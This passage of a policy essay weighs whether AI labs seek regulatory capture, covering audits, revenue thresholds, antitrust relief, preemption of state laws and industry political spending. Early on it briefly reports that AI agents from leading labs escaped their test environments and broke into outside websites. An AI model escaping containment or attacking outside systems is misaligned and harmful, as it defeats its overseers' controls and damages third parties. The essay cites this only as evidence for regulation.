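Carpenter and Moss first ask for an account of the public interest. The labs say that developers of the most capable models can harm outsiders and will test too little unless the law makes them. In June 2026 Amodei cited his own company's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find security flaws he thought could endanger banks and critical infrastructure. ABC News reports that AI agents from leading labs had broken into outside websites after escaping their test environments. These break-ins are enough to show that a lab's mistakes can harm outsiders, although Trump dismisses talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax.

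Liability, which Erickson prefers, is a reasonable alternative and might work well for ordinary harms, but it works less well for the disasters in Anthropic's draft. A start-up that caused $1 billion of damage would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it would deter a large lab. According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft also left the states' common law on liability in place, so audits would not replace liability.

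Whether audits are worth having also depends on how much they reduce competition. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 50 per cent for one that takes in $20 million. If both had a profit margin of 20 per cent before the rule, the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.99 billion, while the small company's $4 million profit becomes a $6 million loss. At that margin, any company with revenue below $50 million would lose money.

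A size threshold changes this a great deal. California's SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, for those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious safety incidents, among other duties. If the whole $10 million in the example came from duties that apply only above $500 million, the burden would look like this:

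| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The barrier no longer stops anyone from starting. A company that reaches $500 million faces a charge of about 2 per cent, which might tempt it to delay some sales but would rarely ruin it. Developers below a threshold are exempt, so Erickson has this backwards when he predicts that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not.

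Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics soon goes out of date as frontier models become ordinary, and then catches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also points out that many such thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. A limit based on computing power can therefore restrict a newcomer with a harmless model and miss one with a dangerous model. SB 53's revenue test protects small firms from the first problem, at least for the law's heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model from those duties.

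Revenue is also an imperfect guide to what a newcomer can afford. A start-up competing at the frontier must raise large sums for chips and staff before it sells anything. If it raised $1 billion, the hypothetical audit would cost 1 per cent of that, and the price of computing power would be a much greater obstacle. The fixed-cost argument is strongest for small companies that build modest models, but a well-drafted frontier law would not cover them.

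Some requirements could exclude a rival no matter how much money it had. Ball notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and cannot guarantee that safeguards stay in place, because anyone who has the model can remove them. Cimino said states should remain free to make rules on a lab's capacity to shut down a model. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A strict shutdown rule could therefore end the release of open models at the frontier, even by a company as rich as Meta. Such a rule might still be justified if open models were dangerous enough, but it is a more plausible entry barrier than the cost of an audit.

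### Whether the labs caused it, and meant to

Anyone making this claim must next show that policy has moved toward the industry and away from the public. No federal law has yet moved policy that way, and a failed attempt does not count as capture. State laws offer a better test. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which spares small developers its most expensive duties, and that is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden start-ups with paperwork.

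Intent is harder to judge. Erickson thinks his strongest evidence is a line in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay that called for labs to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the American government mediated discussions between labs, or at least enabled them. This shows that he knew an agreement between competitors might be illegal, but not that he wanted to exclude anyone, since a person who sincerely wanted a slowdown would face the same legal problem.

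Other explanations fit the October draft at least as well. ABC News connects the labs' warnings to the capital they hope to raise on the stock market, where a reputation for caution may help. Hashim thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself from arbitrary orders after a hostile administration had targeted it. A lab could have all these motives and also believe in the danger.

The lobbying has so far achieved little at the federal level, and Anthropic is rewriting its draft. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If congressional offices did ask for the October text, as Cimino and Amodei say, they share responsibility for it. That would not excuse the company, because a politician can invite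 an industry to write its own rules, but it would make it harder to tell who influenced whom.

### Permission to slow down together

The labs' request for relief from antitrust law looks more like an ordinary cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less. Sacks told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks also told them to go ahead without anyone's permission, and that Congress had already written the antitrust bill they asked for.

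An antitrust exemption alone would be a poor way to keep out rivals. If only the leading labs slowed down, their competitors would catch up, and Erickson himself estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind. The incumbents would gain more from a law that made everyone slow down, much as the railroads hoped to gain from the Interstate Commerce Act. Ball also gives an innocent reason for some relief, which is that labs could avoid duplicating safety research by sharing it, but risk breaking antitrust law if they do so directly. An exemption limited to exchanging test results would give little cover for a cartel, far less than one that let labs agree on release dates. Customers would need strong evidence of danger to accept such agreements.

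### Accusing the accusers

Some supporters of regulation respond by alleging "reverse regulatory capture". They argue that a company that wants no rules can win support from people who distrust big business by describing every proposed rule as a favour to its competitors. Yackee's finding that groups are more inclined to allege capture after losing a dispute makes this plausible. These supporters suggest that anyone who doubts a lab that asks for regulation should be equally sceptical of a company or investor that opposes it.

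This is a fair rule for weighing testimony, and it counts against nearly everyone here. Amodei runs a company that might gain from an entry barrier. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI often gain from fewer rules. Lonsdale's criticism seems to go against his stake in Anthropic, but his firm backs other technology companies too. After discounting all their testimony, we still do not know what an audit costs or whether it would catch a dangerous model. Financial interests on either side don't settle whether a rule is good or whether an accusation of capture is true.

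Checking what people said before they had money at stake helps a little. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, several years before he co-founded Anthropic, so its lobbyists probably didn't invent his concern. But a lab can sincerely believe a rule is needed and also profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" describes alliances between groups that have these two motives. It comes from the laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers welcomed for the business.

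A more useful test is whether a lab supports versions of a rule that would be worse for it and better for its small rivals. By that standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts in its favour. Continued support would count against the company if the bill were revised to drop any exemption for small developers, or to require, without an explanation of why the danger made it necessary, a shutdown capacity that open models cannot have.

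### Private overseers in place of an agency

Ball thinks a central regulator is a poor choice for practical and political-economic reasons. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The proposal has some appeal as a guard against capture. An industry that captures a single agency controls the whole system, but if there were several private bodies, a developer that found one under a rival's influence could go to another. Because joining is voluntary, none of them could stop a newcomer from operating. Ball would also apply oversight to whole companies instead of individual models, which avoids relying on model thresholds that go out of date.

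Competition between overseers can also make capture easier. Bullock's warning about Anthropic's evaluators applies here, since a developer that can choose its overseer has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Ball includes safeguards against overseers competing to be lenient, but the government has to enforce them, so firms would still have a reason to try to influence it. Mowshowitz raises a related problem with Anthropic's draft. The evaluator a lab picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that lab, so officials might not learn that the evaluator was too friendly.

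Ball's system could also create the entry barrier that it seems to avoid. Certification would have a fixed cost, and the protection from lawsuits might be worth a great deal. A start-up that could not afford certification could still sell its models, but it would face legal claims that its larger rivals would not.

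## Judging the claim that AI labs weaken or block rules

Much of the academic work on AI capture argues, contrary to Erickson, that the industry gets too little regulation. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, explains how this could happen. Policymakers need time to learn what harm a new technology does, and meanwhile the industry grows and gains political power. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be able to block those rules. Firms that benefit from this delay don't need to capture an agency, because no agency has any rules to enforce yet.

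### Interviews and news reports

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews at the start of that year with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or steering the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence policy through the researchers they fund, came up in 10.

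Most of the experts worried about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars.

Wei and colleagues define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, so a policy that helps the industry but that the industry did not influence does not count. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against calling it captured while the debate is still going on.

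Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories, sampled from a search for coverage of AI policy around four events: the British AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act in 2023–24, the South Korean summit in 2024 and the Paris summit in 2025.

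Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances. The most common kinds were efforts to shape public debate and knowledge, and breaches or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

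These numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles and only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The low initial agreement also suggests that applying the categories takes a lot of judgement. Many of the instances are not capture under any definition discussed so far. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it hasn't changed the law or got an agency to undermine it.

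Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs and that their results do not show any effect on regulation. Their title and their call to treat capture as an emergency imply more than that, partly because they define capture to include industries that "influence, manipulate, or undermine" the agencies overseeing them. If influence alone counts as capture, almost every industry has captured its regulators.

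The two studies don't provide all three of the proofs that Carpenter and Moss require. The first proof concerns the public interest. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and although nearly all the experts wanted it to prevent harm, that goal doesn't determine how strict an audit should be. The second proof is missing because neither study compares a policy before and after companies intervened. Both studies are more useful for the third proof, because they give good reason to think that companies try hard to influence policy, but they don't show that the companies succeeded.

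A historian could test one of the cases in the interviews more directly. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act to exempt the company from some requirements. The historian could compare successive drafts of the Act with what Mistral asked for. The final Act still put obligations on developers of general-purpose models, so Mistral did not get everything it wanted. Even if it had won the exemption, Posner would have called the result interest-group legislation rather than regulatory capture.

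### Influence that leaves few traces

Wei and colleagues have an answer to the complaint about proof. They used interviews because most information about industry influence is not public, and they consider capture hard to measure. Agenda-setting is especially hard to trace. If a company persuades officials early on that AI regulation would hand victory to China, they may never draft the rule the company feared, leaving no weakened text to compare with an original.

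Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies hold much of the evidence about AI's harms, so a government that waits for strong evidence before it requires disclosure may never get it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

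The same complaint applies to strict standards for proving capture. If companies keep their dealings with officials private, an accuser can't meet the standards even when the accusation is true. But outsiders can't tell hidden influence from no influence, so a lower standard would wrongly implicate innocent companies. The better response is to require officials to disclose their meetings and the drafts they receive, although most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb the industry.

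Some influence does leave a record, because American agencies generally have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and they publish most of what they receive. Under the theory of information capture, companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They extracted the sources that each comment cited and compared different kinds of commenter.

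Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

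This is useful evidence against one route to capture, but counting citations does not show whom the agencies listened to. A lab can tell an official something important about its models without citing anything. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them. Evidence about agencies' responses is also hard to interpret. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

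### The attempt to override state laws

The fight over state AI laws is a better test because some companies openly want to remove particular rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again to block enforcement of the state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

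Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

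Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also create federal requirements in all three areas, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

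On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

People use "override" for all of these proposals, but their effects on safety rules differ:

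| Type of override | State with strict rules | State with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government blocks state rules and adds none | Loses its rules | Stays without rules |
| Federal rules replace state rules | Drops to the federal level | Rises to the federal level |
| Federal rules set a floor | Keeps its rules | Rises to the federal level |

Only the first type clearly weakens regulation. It resembles the banking agencies' override of state mortgage laws, which Carpenter and Moss thought a plausible example of capture. The executive order comes closest to the first type, since the task force can challenge state laws but cannot write federal ones. The second type could help or harm the public, depending on how strict the federal rules are and how many states would have acted without them. A company might also prefer the second type simply because one set of rules is cheaper to follow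 than fifty.

The executive order is therefore the best candidate for corrosive capture, but an elected president issued it, which Carpenter and Moss think makes capture less likely. A critic would have to show that the industry got the president to do something he would not otherwise have done. If Congress passed an override mainly to save the labs money, Posner would call it interest-group legislation.

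### What the industry's money has bought

The industry has paid for influence. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The Center, which wants stricter rules on campaign money, says the industry's earlier spending on Trump's incoming administration produced clear "returns" in policy influence.

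The order of events is consistent with this claim but does not prove it. The Center dates the heavy spending from late 2024, but the Republican platform had promised in July of that year to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Although that promise did not concern state laws, it suggests that Trump's party was inclined to deregulate AI before most of the money arrived. Donors often support politicians who agree with them, so a donation followed by a favourable policy is weak evidence that the donation caused the policy.

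The midterm spending is easier to assess because we know the results. The main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

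Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost.

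A political spending network can report an impressive record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups imitated, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

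The money may have had an effect even where it failed to win elections. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power came from lawmakers' fear of them, and a politician may avoid a fight with a group that has not yet spent anything. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million four months before Trump's order. But if the aim was to get Congress to override state laws, the spending has failed so far, and since the election Trahan has moved toward protecting the stricter state laws. The AI industry also spent heavily on both sides, so it is hard to attribute any result to it as a whole.

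Colorado offers better evidence that a company helped weaken a rule. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It is uncertain whether the lawsuits caused the change, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original Act and the legislature had already postponed it once. Even if xAI was responsible, Posner would not call it capture, because Colorado's legislature changed its own law.

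### Agencies that firms could capture

The FTC's proposed statement comes closer to Posner's definition of regulatory capture than anything else in the dispute over state laws. Congress created the commission to regulate business, AI companies are among the businesses it regulates, and EPIC argues that the commission has no authority to override state law. If AI companies had gotten the commission to shield them from consumer protection laws, they would have turned it against its purpose.

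However, the president had directed the commission by executive order to issue a statement on this subject. The companies might have influenced the commission through him. It is unclear from Posner's definition whether such indirect influence counts as capture, and an agency that follows an elected president's policy is not obviously the vassal of an industry. The proposal shows only what the commission did, so evidence that companies had supplied the commission's legal theory or drafted the proposal's text would make the accusation much stronger.

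The EU AI Office could also fit. It supervises general-purpose AI models under a law whose stated purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so there is a legislative aim that companies could subvert. The main evidence concerns a code of practice that tells developers how to comply with the law. Birhane and colleagues cite a claim that the code, which companies helped to draft, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

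If that is accurate, it shows a shift toward the industry, but others also wanted lighter rules. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for deregulation, and the Commission has proposed simplifying the AI Act. The Act also aims to promote the use of AI, so officials could defend a lighter code as balancing its two purposes. To show capture in Posner's sense, someone would have to match the deleted protections to companies' requests and show that the Office yielded despite its own view of what the Act required.

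The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a poorer fit, because it tests models that labs submit voluntarily. A lab that withholds a model makes the Center less useful, but does not break a rule or subvert a duty. This could change if Congress gave the Center regulatory powers. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the June House draft would have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Callander recommends that legislators assign authority over AI early, to a new agency or a carefully chosen existing one, so that companies cannot choose the friendliest regulator. He accepts that this would also give the industry a reason to capture that agency.
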